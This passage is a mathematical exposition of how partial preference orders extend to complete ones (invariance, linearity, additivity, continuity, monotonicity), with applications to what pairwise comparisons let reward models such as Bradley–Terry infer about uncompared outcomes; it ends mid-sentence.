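Other pairs can be ranked either way. For example, if wine on day t scores 2t and socks on day t score 2t + 3, the resulting order satisfies all the comparisons and puts wine on day 2 above socks on day 0. The order with all the socks on top ranks those two the other way.

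A preorder is the intersection of its completions, but this example shows that a coherent preorder need not be the intersection of its invariant completions. Caradonna and Chambers overlook this in a corollary of the 2025 paper, where they claim that every preorder unaffected by scaling is the intersection of complete orders that are also unaffected by scaling. A counterexample is someone who prefers any quantity of apples to twice as many bananas and also to half as many, with no other preferences between different baskets. If one banana were at least as good as one apple, we would have

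1 banana ≽ 1 apple ≻ 2 bananas ≽ 2 apples ≻ 1 banana.

So every scale-invariant completion ranks one apple above one banana, although the preorder does not rank them. The other half of the corollary, that a scale-invariant completion exists, still holds because it follows from the theorem.

### When the order of the transformations matters

Tjalling Koopmans proposed a version of stationarity in 1960 for endless streams of consumption. It requires that the ranking of two streams stay the same when both are delayed by a day and the same item is put in front of each. These ways of adding an item do not commute, because a stream that starts with an apple and then a banana differs from one that starts with a banana and then an apple.

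In a draft of the later paper, Caradonna and Chambers (2024) use streams of fruit. Let one stream consist of figs every day and the other of grapes every day, and write (apple, figs) for an apple today and figs from tomorrow on. Someone reports four preferences:

- (apple, figs) ≻ (banana, grapes)
- (banana, figs) ≻ (apple, grapes)
- (cherry, grapes) ≻ (dragonfruit, figs)
- (dragonfruit, grapes) ≻ (cherry, figs)

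Adding the same items to the start of both streams in these comparisons never creates a cycle, because no stream that loses one comparison wins another. The relation and all its transformed copies therefore meet every condition of the theorem except commutativity.

But no complete order that satisfies Koopmans's condition contains these preferences, since it would have to rank figs against grapes. If grapes were at least as good as figs, then

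(apple, figs) ≻ (banana, grapes) ≽ (banana, figs) ≻ (apple, grapes) ≽ (apple, figs).

If figs were at least as good as grapes, the other two reports would produce the same kind of cycle with cherries and dragonfruit. This is the fifth example in the 2023 note, which misprints two of the four comparisons. The later versions correct them.

The theorem would have exposed the conflict if the order of the first items did not matter. Write {apple, cherry} + figs for a stream that begins with those two fruits in either order. Adding one more fruit to both sides of each report would then give

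{apple, cherry} + figs ≻ {banana, cherry} + grapes ≻ {banana, dragonfruit} + figs ≻ {apple, dragonfruit} + grapes ≻ {apple, cherry} + figs.

With real streams, the first two links of this cycle don't connect, because the first report gives a stream that starts with a cherry and then a banana, while the next link requires one that starts with the banana.

For families that do not commute, the 2025 paper replaces cycles of comparisons with a calculus of prohibitions. A prohibition lists comparisons that cannot all hold together. The first two fruit reports yield "not grapes ≽ figs", and the other two yield "not figs ≽ grapes". Suppose one prohibition lists x ≽ y and the comparisons in A, and another lists y ≻ x and the comparisons in B. Every complete order has either x ≽ y or y ≻ x, so the comparisons in A and B cannot all hold together. Caradonna and Chambers call this step a collapse. They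 prove that an invariant completion exists if and only if repeated collapses never produce the empty prohibition, which no order can satisfy. In the fruit example, a single collapse produces it, so no invariant completion exists.

The proof translates the problem into propositional logic and relies on John Alan Robinson's 1965 theorem about automated proof. The same calculus also identifies every forced ranking, each of which corresponds to a derivable prohibition that contains a single pair. This generality can require more computation, because searching through sets of prohibitions can take far longer than searching for cycles. Caradonna and Chambers concede that the condition may be hard to verify in practice.

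Duggan (1999), in *A general extension theorem for binary relations*, proved a theorem on extending relations to strict orderings that covers a wider range of requirements than invariance. The theorem of Dushnik and Miller and several others are special cases of it. Caradonna and Chambers interpret Duggan's result as showing that, for a broad class of rationality conditions, preferences that satisfy a condition on some of the outcomes can never refute the hypothesis that it holds on all of them.

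Suzumura's theorem requires that the transitive closure not reverse a strict comparison. Demuynck (2009), in *A general extension result with applications to convexity, homotheticity and monotonicity*, replaces the closure with a more general function that can also add the comparisons implied by a further requirement. In the fruit example, the smallest transitive and coherent relation containing the four reports reverses none of them, yet no completion exists. The function must therefore satisfy conditions of its own, and anyone who applies Demuynck's theorem must check them for the requirement at hand. The theorem for commuting families does not need this check, but unlike Demuynck's, it does not cover convexity.

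### The independence axiom

A lottery assigns probabilities to prizes. The independence axiom of expected utility theory requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leave their ranking unchanged:

p ≽ q if and only if αp + (1 − α)r ≽ αq + (1 − α)r,

for every lottery r and every α with 0 < α ≤ 1. This is an invariance requirement whose transformations are the mixtures. In *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004), Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok studied people who satisfy the axiom but leave some lotteries unranked. They showed that, given a continuity condition, such a preference always has a completion that satisfies the axioms of expected utility.

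Mixtures do not commute, because the lottery mixed in last keeps its full weight while the weight of the earlier one shrinks. But Caradonna and Chambers still derive a version of the result, without continuity, from their theorem for commuting families. They move to a larger space where the weights on prizes may be negative and need not sum to one, and rank μ above ν whenever μ − ν is a positive multiple of p − q for some lotteries with p ≽ q. Adding the same vector to both sides does not change this ranking, and additions commute. The theorem therefore extends the ranking to a complete one on the larger space, which they then restrict to the lotteries.

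The completed order satisfies independence when α is rational. Suppose it had p ≽ q but ½q ≻ ½p. Adding ½q to both sides gives q ≻ ½p + ½q, and adding ½p gives ½p + ½q ≻ p, so q ≻ p, which contradicts p ≽ q. The same reasoning works for thirds, fifths and so on, but it does not apply to irrational α.

Caradonna and Chambers summarize the 2004 result by saying that independence on a small set of lotteries is always consistent with independence on all lotteries. Taken literally, this is too strong. Their own version starts from a preorder on all lotteries that already satisfies the axiom for fractional mixtures. Comparisons among a few lotteries can conflict through mixtures that lie outside the set, as in the choices that Maurice Allais described in 1953:

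| Lottery | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Let L be a lottery that pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Lottery A combines an 11 percent chance of $1 million with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, and B combines an 11 percent chance of L with an 89 percent chance of $1 million. C and D are the same as A and B, respectively, except that the 89 percent chance is of nothing. Many people prefer A to B and D to C. By independence, the first preference requires $1 million ≻ L and the second requires L ≻ $1 million. Independence does not apply if we compare only the four lotteries, so the preferences cannot violate it there. The guarantee applies only after we have added every comparison that mixing implies and found that none of them reverses a strict preference.

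### From invariance to linearity

A linear reward r(x) = w·φ(x) + b ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of their features. Adding the same vector to both sides of a comparison, or multiplying both sides by the same positive number, does not change the resulting order on feature vectors, but neither property is enough to make an order linear.

Mabrouk, in *On the extension of a preorder under translation invariance*, proved that some complete orders on the real numbers are preserved by addition but not by scaling. The same can happen on a smaller set, the numbers s + t√2 with s and t rational, ranked by the value of s − t√2. Adding the same number to any two of them preserves their order. But 1 ranks above 0 and √2 ranks below 0, so multiplying 1 and 0 by √2 reverses their order.

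Gorokhovik (2024), in *Internal structure and analytical representation of compatible preference relations*, requires strict rankings of vectors to be invariant under both addition and positive scaling. Such a ranking depends only on the difference between two vectors. The differences that count as improvements form a convex cone, so the sum of two improvements is an improvement, and so is any positive multiple of one. Gorokhovik proves that every such ranking has completions with the same properties and is their intersection.

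Even these completions may not be linear. A lexicographic order on pairs of numbers compares the first coordinates and uses the second only to break ties. No weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ can reproduce it. Since (0, 1) ranks above (0, 0), w₂ must be positive. Since (1, −n) also ranks above (0, 0) for every n, w₁ must exceed n·w₂ for every n, which is impossible for any real number w₁. In general, Gorokhovik represents these orders with step-linear functions, which he builds from a chain of linear functions.

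### When a linear reward fits the comparisons

The lexicographic order escapes every linear reward only through infinitely many comparisons. For a finite dataset there is an exact test. Suppose the features are fixed and an annotator reports xᵢ ≻ yᵢ for i = 1, …, n. Let dᵢ = φ(xᵢ) − φ(yᵢ). A linear reward agrees with every report if w·dᵢ > 0 for all i. Such a w exists if and only if there are no numbers λᵢ ≥ 0, at least one of them positive, with

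λ₁d₁ + … + λₙdₙ = 0.

One direction is immediate. If such λᵢ exist, taking the dot product of the equation with w gives Σ λᵢ(w·dᵢ) = 0. This is impossible because every term is non-negative and at least one is positive.

For the other direction, suppose no combination is zero. Then the weighted averages of the dᵢ form a closed and bounded set that does not contain the origin. Let w be the point in this set closest to the origin. Then w·dᵢ ≥ |w|² > 0 for every i, because otherwise a short step from w towards dᵢ would stay in the set and come closer to the origin.

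The criterion also determines which rankings the data force. Suppose that some w fits the data, and let d = φ(x) − φ(y) for an uncompared pair. Then x ≻ y under every linear reward that fits the data if and only if d is a combination of the dᵢ with non-negative coefficients that are not all zero. The set of all non-negative combinations is again a convex cone.

If d is such a combination, then w·d > 0 for every w that fits. If d lies outside the cone, some plane through the origin separates d from the cone, so some v has v·dᵢ ≥ 0 for all i but v·d < 0. Adding a small enough positive multiple of a fitting w to v makes all the observed inequalities strict and keeps the product with d negative. The sum gives a linear reward that fits the data and ranks y above x. When d = 0, the outcomes have the same features, so every linear reward ties them.

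The same framework covers reported ties. A tie with feature difference e requires w·e = 0, so its coefficient in the combinations may have either sign.

Suppose that the first feature of a response counts its worked examples and the second counts its diagrams. An annotator prefers two examples to one diagram, and two diagrams to one example:

(2, 0) ≻ (0, 1) and (0, 2) ≻ (1, 0).

The differences are d₁ = (2, −1) and d₂ = (−1, 2), which sum to (1, 1). Every linear reward that fits must therefore rank (1, 1), a response with one of each, above (0, 0), a response with neither. The reports require 2w₁ > w₂ and 2w₂ > w₁, and adding these gives w₁ + w₂ > 0. The cone also contains (1, 0) = (2d₁ + d₂)/3, so a single example is better than nothing, and by symmetry so is a single diagram. The reports don't determine whether an example beats a diagram, since w₁/w₂ can lie anywhere between ½ and 2.

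Without linearity, the two reports would determine the order of only their own pairs, but linearity extends them to every pair whose difference, or its reverse, points into a cone about 143 degrees wide. The cone and its reverse cover about 80 percent of all directions in the plane. This share falls quickly as features are added. In a ten-dimensional feature space, ten reports with mutually perpendicular differences determine the order for only one direction in 512. With fewer reports than features, the cone is flat and almost every direction lies outside it.

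Now suppose the annotator also reports (0, 0) ≻ (1, 1), perhaps because a response with both an example and a diagram feels cluttered. The three reports concern six different outcomes, so they contain no cycle, and 90 of the 720 strict orderings of those outcomes agree with all three. None of the 90 comes from a linear reward, because the new difference is d₃ = (−1, −1) and d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0.

Invariance under addition alone rules out these orderings. Adding a vector to both sides of the first report gives (2, −1) ≻ (0, 0), and adding one to both sides of the second gives (1, 1) ≻ (2, −1). Together with the new report, these form a cycle, which passes through an impossible response with minus one diagrams. When all the features are whole numbers, every conflict with linearity is a cycle of this kind, because we can then choose whole numbers for the λᵢ and apply the i-th report λᵢ times.

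Linear programming finds either a suitable w or a set of λᵢ that proves none exists. If none exists and there are k features, some group of at most k + 1 reports is already in conflict, so a failed test can identify a small group to re-examine.

The features may be at fault rather than the annotator. Suppose we add a third feature, the product of the first two, which is 1 for the cluttered response and 0 for the other five. The weights (1, 1, −3) then fit all three reports. But if the annotator had made only the first two reports, the model with the extra feature would no longer predict that (1, 1) beats (0, 0). Reward model training usually adjusts the features along with the weights, so the criterion constrains a trained model only once its features are fixed.

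### Complete, additive and still not linear

In the last example the annotator had compared only a few of the outcomes. Even a complete order can satisfy a natural additivity condition without being linear. Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed this for judgments of probability in 1959, disproving a conjecture by Bruno de Finetti.

Take a finite set of states of the world, exactly one of which will occur. An event is a set of states, and A ≽ B now means that a person considers A at least as likely as B. As Caradonna and Chambers define it, a qualitative probability is a complete order on the events in which adding states to an event never makes it less likely, the event containing all the states is strictly more likely than the empty one, and

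A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ C

whenever C has no states in common with A or B. This last condition is again a form of invariance, although each transformation applies only to events that do not overlap C. De Finetti's conjecture was that every qualitative probability agrees with some assignment of numerical probabilities to the states. Such an assignment is a linear reward whose features record which states an event contains.

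Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found a counterexample with five states. To construct one, give states 1 to 5 the weights 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10, and rank events by total weight. Exactly four pairs of events with no states in common have equal weight. Break those ties as follows:

| More likely | Less likely | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 3} | {4} | 6 |
| {1, 4} | {2, 3} | 7 |
| {3, 4} | {1, 5} | 11 |
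| {2, 5} | {1, 3, 4} | 12 |

All the remaining ties come from adding the same states to both events in one of these rows, so we break each one in the same direction as its row. No three events have the same weight, so this cannot create a cycle, and the result is a qualitative probability. But states 1, 3 and 4 appear twice in each of the first two columns, and states 2 and 5 appear once in each, so the two columns have the same total under any numerical probabilities. The four rankings require the first column's total to be larger. Of the sixteen ways to break the four ties, only this one and its exact reverse rule out every assignment of probabilities.

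Dana Scott gave a complete set of conditions in *Measurement Structures and Linear Inequalities* (1964). They apply to any two lists of events, A₁, …, Aₙ and B₁, …, Bₙ, such that each state occurs equally often in both. If Aᵢ ≽ Bᵢ for every i except the last, then Aₙ must not be strictly more likely than Bₙ. A qualitative probability agrees with numerical probabilities if and only if it meets this condition for all such lists. The condition is called a "cancellation condition" because the states cancel when we add up the two sides, and it is the cone criterion with whole-number coefficients. The four rows above violate it with n = 4.

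Caradonna and Chambers use Scott's result to turn these conditions back into a search for cycles. They represent each event as a list of ones and zeros that marks its states, then allow every list of whole numbers, including lists such as (2, 0, −1, 0, 0) that correspond to no event. Adding the same list to both sides of a comparison produces a transformed copy of it, and these transformations commute. A qualitative probability agrees with numerical probabilities exactly when its comparisons and all their transformed copies contain no cycle with a strict comparison. Additivity among events is too weak to guarantee this because a cycle may include lists that are not events.

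The same method applies to rewards that add up separate scores for separate attributes, such as accuracy and length. Here the preferred and rejected responses cancel when each value of each attribute occurs equally often on both sides. Suppose an annotator prefers a long response to a short one when both are accurate, and a short response to a long one when both are wrong. Of the two preferred responses, exactly one is accurate and exactly one is long, and the same is true of the two rejected responses. No sum of an accuracy score and a length score can therefore fit both preferences, even though it is reasonable to prefer a wrong answer to be shorter.

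## Continuity, and what finitely many comparisons can establish

Continuity is a much weaker requirement than additivity. It means that a small enough change in an outcome's features changes its reward only slightly, and neural networks built from the usual components satisfy it. But some complete orders cannot be represented by any reward function, continuous or not.

### Orders that no real-valued function represents

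No real-valued function, including a weighted sum, reproduces the lexicographic order on pairs of real numbers. Suppose some function u did. For every real number s, (s, 1) ranks above (s, 0), so some rational number q(s) lies between u(s, 0) and u(s, 1). If s < t, then u(s, 1) < u(t, 0), so q(s) < q(t). Each real number would then have its own rational number, which is impossible because the rationals are countable (a sequence can list them all) and the reals are not.

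Completing sensible comparisons can yield an order that no reward model can produce. Chebotarev (2001), in *Extending Utility Functions on Arbitrary Sets*, considers the rule that one vector is at least as good as another if it is at least as high in every coordinate. Ranking vectors by the sum of their coordinates completes this rule, and the sum is a utility function for that ranking. Lexicographic order also completes the rule, but has no utility function.

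Gérard Debreu found the missing condition in 1954. A complete order is order-separable if there is a countable set D of outcomes such that, whenever y ≻ x, some d in D satisfies y ≽ d ≽ x. A complete order has a utility function if and only if it is order-separable. To construct one, list the members of D as d₁, d₂, … and let

u(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁿ over all n with x ≽ dₙ + Σ 2⁻ⁿ over all n with x ≻ dₙ.

If y ≻ x, u(y) contains every term in u(x), plus a further term from the d that lies between them. That term is in the second sum if d ties with x and in the first if d ranks above x. Lexicographic order fails the condition because any d between (s, 0) and (s, 1) must have first coordinate s, so D would need a separate member for every real number s.

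If the outcomes are countable, D can contain all of them. There are countably many finite texts, so every complete order on texts has a utility function. Lexicographic order also has a utility function on a finite grid. For example, if both coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 99, 100x₁ + x₂ represents it.

### Extending a continuous order

A complete order on a feature space is continuous if, for every outcome x, the outcomes ranked strictly above x form an open set and so do those ranked strictly below x. A small enough change in an outcome's features then preserves its strict ranking against x. Any continuous utility function induces a continuous order. Conversely, a continuous order that has a utility function also has a continuous one.

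The proof uses Debreu's open gap lemma. Suppose larger numbers are better on [0, 2], and let u(x) = x up to 1 and u(x) = x + 1 above 1. This function represents the order but jumps at 1. Subtracting 1 from every value above 2 removes the jump without changing any ranking. The lemma guarantees that a suitable increasing transformation always exists.

We can extend a preference order with a continuous utility function from part of a space to the whole by extending the utility function. Tietze's theorem guarantees a continuous extension if the part is closed and the space is normal, meaning that any two disjoint closed sets lie inside disjoint open sets. Every metric space (a space with a notion of distance) is normal, including ordinary feature spaces.

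In 1993 Gyoseob Yi studied the corresponding property for orders, which may have no utility function. A space has Yi's extension property if every continuous complete order on a closed subset extends to a continuous complete order on the whole space. Gutiérrez García, Induráin and Kubiak (2009), in *Topological properties based on continuous extension of total preorders*, show that every space with this property is normal. Given disjoint closed sets A and B, they tie the members of A, tie the members of B, and rank B above A. This order is continuous on the closed set A ∪ B, so it extends to the whole space. If some outcome c ranks strictly between A and B, then the outcomes below c and those above c form disjoint open sets containing A and B. If there is no such c, the outcomes below B and those above A form these sets.

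Normality alone does not guarantee Yi's property. The counterexample is an infinite-dimensional space with uncountably many perpendicular directions, which is normal but not separable, meaning that it has no countable dense subset. Gutiérrez García and colleagues cite *Some results on representation and extension of preferences* (Candeal, Hervés and Induráin, 1998) for the result that a separably connected metric space has Yi's property if and only if it is separable. A space is separably connected if any two of its points lie in a connected, separable subset.

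A feature space with k real coordinates meets both conditions. Vectors with rational coordinates form a countable dense subset, and a line segment joins any two points. A continuous order on a closed subset of this space can therefore always be extended to a continuous order on the whole space. Finite sets are closed, and every order on a finite set is continuous. If the six outcomes in the example of summaries and programs have different feature vectors, all 63 completions extend to continuous orders on the whole feature space.

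The subset has to be closed. Suppose someone ranks the numbers in (0, 1] by sin(1/x). This order is continuous, but it has no continuous extension to 0. Numbers from the top and bottom of the ranking both occur arbitrarily close to 0, so 0 would have to rank at least as high as the top and no higher than the bottom.

Continuity doesn't single out one extension either. Let F be a continuous utility function that fits the data on a closed set S, and let dist(x, S) be the distance from x to the nearest point of S. For any number t,

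F(x) + t · dist(x, S)

is also continuous and agrees with F on S. At a point z outside S, the distance is positive, so a suitable t gives z any value at all. A new response with new features can thus rank above every response in a finite dataset, below all of them or anywhere in between.

With infinitely many comparisons, continuity can force further rankings. If someone ranks each of the outcomes 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … at least as high as y, every continuous completion must rank 0 at least as high as y. But if a preorder on a feature space already contains all such limits, continuity forces no further rankings. This follows from a theorem of Vladimir Levin, which *Time functions as utilities* (2009) describes as the continuous analogue of Szpilrajn's theorem. Such a preorder has x ≽ y exactly when every continuous function that respects it gives x at least as high a value as y.

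### Orders that must also respect dominance

Sometimes part of the ranking is known before anyone makes a comparison. Suppose two features measure accuracy and brevity, and both are desirable. One response dominates another if it scores at least as high on both features and higher on at least one. A reward is strictly monotone if it always gives the dominating response the higher value.

A function may have a continuous extension but no monotone one. One example assigns the values 1, 2, 3 and so on to the points (−1, −1), (−2, −1/2), (−3, −1/3) and so on. None of these points dominates another, so the function is monotone on them. They also form a closed set, so the function has a continuous extension by Tietze's theorem. But (0, 0) dominates them all, so a monotone extension would need a value there that exceeds every whole number, and no real number does.

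Even with a single feature and bounded values, a strictly increasing function may have no strictly increasing extension. Let f(x) = x for 0 ≤ x < 1 and f(2) = 1. A strictly increasing extension would need a value at 1 that is at least 1, because it must exceed f(x) = x for every x in [0, 1), and also less than f(2) = 1, which is impossible.

Chebotarev's theorem describes when such conflicts arise, leaving continuity aside. Suppose f is defined on a set P of outcomes. The function is "gap-safe increasing" if it respects the dominance order and, whenever x′ dominates x, the greatest lower bound of f on the members of P at or above x′ is strictly greater than the least upper bound of f on those at or below x. (Chebotarev adds an artificial best and worst outcome to cover unbounded cases.) Provided that the dominance order has a utility function, f has a strictly monotone extension if and only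 if it is gap-safe increasing.

Finite data always pass this test if f is strictly monotone on them. The two bounds are then values of f at actual outcomes p and p′, and p′ dominates p because p′ ≽ x′ ≻ x ≽ p. But the resulting extension need not be continuous. *Extending Utility Representations of Partial Orders* points out that an explicit formula for monotone extensions can introduce jumps even when the original function has none.

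In *Extension of Monotonic Functions and Representation of Preferences*, Evren and Hüsseinov (2021) consider a continuous, strictly monotone function on a compact set (in a feature space, one that is closed and bounded). They prove that, for a large class of spaces that includes ordinary feature spaces, the function extends to the whole space and remains continuous and strictly monotone. An older theorem of Leopoldo Nachbin covers weakly monotone functions, which may give an outcome the same value as one it dominates. *Normally preordered spaces and utilities* (2011) explains that Tietze's theorem for bounded functions is the special case of Nachbin's theorem in which no outcome dominates another.

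### Finite experiments and wrong limits

These theorems establish that extensions exist. For learning, it also matters whether the extensions that fit a growing dataset approach the person's own order. In *Preference Identification* (2018), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert study an experimenter who offers a subject one pair of outcomes after another. The subject has a continuous complete order ≽* on all outcomes and always chooses according to it. The offered outcomes come from a set with members arbitrarily close to every possible outcome, and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair in that set. After k questions, the experimenter picks some continuous complete order ≽ₖ that fits all the answers so far.

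Suppose the outcomes are the numbers from 0 to 1, the subject prefers larger numbers, and the questions use only rational numbers strictly between 0 and 1. The answers to all the questions together would settle how 0 compares with 1, because any continuous order that agreed with them would have 1 ≽ ¾ ≻ ¼ ≽ 0.

Yet after any finite number of questions, some continuous order that fits the answers ranks 0 strictly above 1. Suppose the questions so far have used only 0.01, 0.02, …, 0.99. Let u(x) = x from 0.01 upwards, and let u fall in a straight line from 2 at x = 0 to 0.01 at x = 0.01. This function agrees with every answer but ranks 0 above 1, since u(0) = 2 and u(1) = 1. A question about 0.001 would rule out this function, but one with a steeper line closer to 0 would still fit.

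The failure can extend to every pair. Chambers and colleagues prove this for outcomes that form a box in a space with any number of features. Whatever the subject's preferences, the experimenter can choose continuous orders that fit every answer and still converge to total indifference.

Their construction divides the box into cells less than 1/k across, so that each outcome used so far lies inside its own cell. They scale the subject's utilities for these outcomes to lie between 0 and 1, and choose a continuous function that equals those utilities at the outcomes and 0 on the cell boundaries. Inside every cell, the function also equals 2 at one point and −2 at another. The function fits all the answers, but for any two outcomes x and y, it equals 2 at some point near x and −2 at some point near y, and also −2 at some point near x and 2 at some point near y.

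The conclusion depends on what it means for orders to converge. Chambers and colleagues use closed convergence, the standard notion for preferences. If x ≽ y in the limit, then for any neighbourhoods of x and y, however small, all sufficiently late estimates rank some outcome near x at least as high as some outcome near y. If x ≽ y fails in the limit, then for some neighbourhoods of x and y, no sufficiently late estimate ranks any outcome near x at least as high as any outcome near y. Each oscillating function has many strict preferences, but the functions converge to indifference because they rank outcomes near any x and y in both directions. Continuity and a perfect fit to the data do not exclude such functions, although a sensible experimenter would not choose them.

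### Conditions that restore convergence

Assuming monotonicity, meaning that more of everything is strictly preferred, excludes them. Suppose that outcomes are vectors of non-negative numbers, that the subject's preferences are monotone, and that the experimenter considers only continuous, monotone orders. Chambers and colleagues prove that any sequence of such orders that fits the answers converges to the subject's own order.

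For example, let the subject rank responses by the sum of two desirable features. The experimenter has never asked about (3, 3) and (4, 1), but the subject has chosen (2.9, 2.9) over (4.1, 1.1). If that choice reveals a strict preference, every admissible estimate must have

(3, 3) ≻ (2.9, 2.9) ≻ (4.1, 1.1) ≻ (4, 1).

Whenever the subject strictly prefers x to y, the experimenter will eventually ask the subject to compare an outcome x′ slightly below x with an outcome y′ slightly above y. The subject will choose x′. Monotonicity ranks x above x′ and y′ above y, so x must rank above y.

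Convergence holds even if the experimenter treats a choice of x over y as showing only that x is at least as good as y. Total indifference fits any set of choices on that reading, but strict monotonicity rules it out. The method requires an agreed direction of improvement, which Chambers and colleagues say is unreasonable to assume in some settings, such as the allocation of school places. The coordinates of a learned representation usually have no such direction either.

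The later version, *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019), replaces monotonicity with two more general conditions. Every candidate order must be locally strict, meaning that whenever x ≽ y, there are outcomes x′ and y′ arbitrarily close to x and y, respectively, with x′ strictly better than y′. This rules out regions where everything ties. The class of candidates must also be closed, meaning that it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of candidates.

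Local strictness alone is not enough. On [0, 1], let uₖ fall linearly from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/k, then rise linearly to 1 at x = 1. Each uₖ gives a locally strict order. Suppose a subject prefers larger numbers and answers finitely many questions, none involving 0. These orders agree with all the answers once k is large enough. In the limit, 0 ties with every other number, but among the other numbers, larger ones are still preferred. So 0.2 ∼ 0 and 0 ∼ 0.8, but 0.8 ≻ 0.2. The limit is neither locally strict nor transitive, although every order in the sequence is both.

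Linear rewards avoid this problem. Chambers and colleagues show that their conditions hold for expected-utility preferences over lotteries with a fixed, finite list of prizes, if we exclude total indifference. These preferences rank lotteries by a weighted sum of their probabilities. If we shift the weights to sum to zero and rescale them to length one, the set of possible weights is closed and bounded, so the limit of a sequence of candidates is also a candidate.

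If a person's preferences over lotteries are linear in the probabilities, the comparisons can all come from one small region, provided that the region extends in every direction in the space of lotteries and the comparisons eventually cover it densely. The estimates then converge to the right order everywhere, including far outside the region. If the preferences are only assumed to be continuous, even complete knowledge of the order within such a region would not determine the ranking of outcomes outside it. Linear extrapolation fails if the comparisons leave some direction untested, because the corresponding weight can then take any value. It also fails if the person's preferences are linear only within the region.

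The convergence results still hold when the subject makes mistakes. In the statistical version of the model, the experimenter draws outcomes at random, and the subject follows the true preference with a probability above one half whenever the two outcomes differ in value. The experimenter then picks the candidate order that contradicts the fewest answers. This estimate converges in probability to the true order if the candidates satisfy the two conditions, the sampling covers the whole space, and exact ties have probability zero. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often the subject makes mistakes or on which pairs.

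### Why utilities are harder to recover than preferences

Developers use a reward model's numbers as well as its order. Suppose a ≻ b ≻ c, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. A language model that produces a or c with equal probability has the same average reward as one that always produces b. Squaring the rewards preserves the order but changes them to 4, 1 and 0, so the first model now averages 2 and the second still averages 1. Training that maximises average reward would favour the first model only under the squared rewards.

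Recovering a preference order doesn't recover the rewards that represent it. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) gives an example in which the experimenter knows the preference exactly from the start, but the utilities still converge to a constant. In a simple version, a, b and c have rewards 1 + 2/k, 1 + 1/k and 1. These rewards represent a ≻ b ≻ c for every k, but as k grows they all converge to 1, which represents total indifference.

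Fixing the best and worst values prevents this collapse, but other failures are still possible. On [0, 1], the functions x, x², x³, … all represent the preference for larger numbers, and all equal 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. But their values at every point below 1 approach 0, so the limit ranks all those points equally. *Preference Identification* proves that if monotone estimates converge to the true order, then for any utility function of that order, we can choose utility functions for the estimates that converge to it, although an arbitrary choice may not converge.

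Comparisons between lotteries can remove the remaining freedom in the choice of utilities. Suppose the worst prize has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. Under expected utility, the utility of a prize x is then the probability p at which the person is indifferent between receiving x for certain and a lottery that gives the best prize with probability p and otherwise the worst. Preferences therefore determine utility, and further comparisons can approximate it. Using this normalisation for monetary prizes, Chambers and colleagues prove that the utilities converge whenever the estimated preferences do. Their theorem also covers several models in which people do not know the probabilities of events.

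For vectors of features, the normalisation instead sets the utility u(x) to the number t for which x ties with (t, …, t), the vector whose coordinates all equal t. The utility must also satisfy a Lipschitz bound, meaning that there is a constant L such that |u(x) − u(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for all x and y, where |x − y| is the distance between the feature vectors. Under these conditions, the utility that agrees with the most answers converges to the true one, even when the subject makes mistakes.

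The guaranteed rate is slow. With ten features, halving the error bound takes about a million times as many comparisons under the theorem as stated, and about a trillion times as many under the weaker exponent that the proof supports. Both figures describe an upper bound, so the actual error may shrink faster. The bound also requires the class of candidate preferences to be simple enough to have a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a standard measure of a class's capacity to fit arbitrary patterns of answers.

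### How far a Lipschitz bound reaches

A Lipschitz bound limits how quickly a reward can change, so knowing its value at one point restricts its values at others. Suppose outcomes have one feature, x, and the reward u has Lipschitz constant L = 2, with u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. At x = 0.1, the reward can differ from u(0) by at most 0.2, so it lies between −0.2 and 0.2. In general, each known value uᵢ at a point xᵢ restricts u(x) to the interval from uᵢ − L|x − xᵢ| to uᵢ + L|x − xᵢ|, and the possible values of u(x) are those in all of these intervals.

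| Feature value | Limits from u(0) = 0 | Limits from u(1) = 1 | Possible rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 | −0.8 to 2.8 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| 0.5 | −1 to 1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.9 | −1.8 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| 1.4 | −2.8 to 2.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 | 0.2 to 1.8 |
| 3 | −6 to 6 | −3 to 5 | −3 to 5 |

The intervals for 0.1 and 0.9 do not overlap, so every admissible reward ranks 0.9 above 0.1, although nobody compared them. The intervals for 0.5 and 0.9 do overlap, and some admissible reward gives both outcomes the value 0.9. Every admissible reward ranks a point at 1.4 above 0, but from 1.5 onwards some do not rank the point above 0. At 3, the reward can be well below u(0) or well above u(1). The bound gives only the range of possible values, and experiments are needed to determine how accurate a trained reward model is at such distances.

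The function that ranked 0 above 1 in the finite experiment has a slope of −199 near 0, which is too steep for a Lipschitz constant of 2. Multiplying it by 0.01 reduces its steepest slope to 1.99 without changing any ranking. The calculation in the table assumes that u(0) and u(1) are exactly one unit apart, but the comparison 1 ≻ 0 shows only which is higher. Unless the scale is fixed, a Lipschitz bound excludes no completion of a finite set of comparisons between outcomes with different features.

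One remedy is to bound the slopes from below as well. *Preference Identification* considers utilities that rise by at least a and at most b for each unit of every feature, where 0 < a < b. If a = 1 and b = 2, raising one feature by three units adds at least 3 to the utility, and lowering another by one unit subtracts at most 2, so making both changes is always an improvement. Rescaling the utility does not affect this conclusion, which depends only on the ratio of b to a. However, the condition is strong because it requires every feature to be desirable and limits how much more one feature can matter than another.

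Even with a known scale, nearby comparisons become scarce as the number of features grows. Five well-placed points put every number between 0 and 1 within 0.1 of at least one of them. For vectors of ten features, each between 0 and 1, the same coverage takes at least 3.9 billion points, because a ball of radius 0.1 fills so little of the ten-dimensional space.

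## How a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks pairs nobody compared

A judgment such as a ≻ b gives the direction of a preference but not its size. The Bradley–Terry model infers sizes from win rates. If annotators choose a over b 60 percent of the time, the difference between the two rewards is the log odds of that choice, log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In general,

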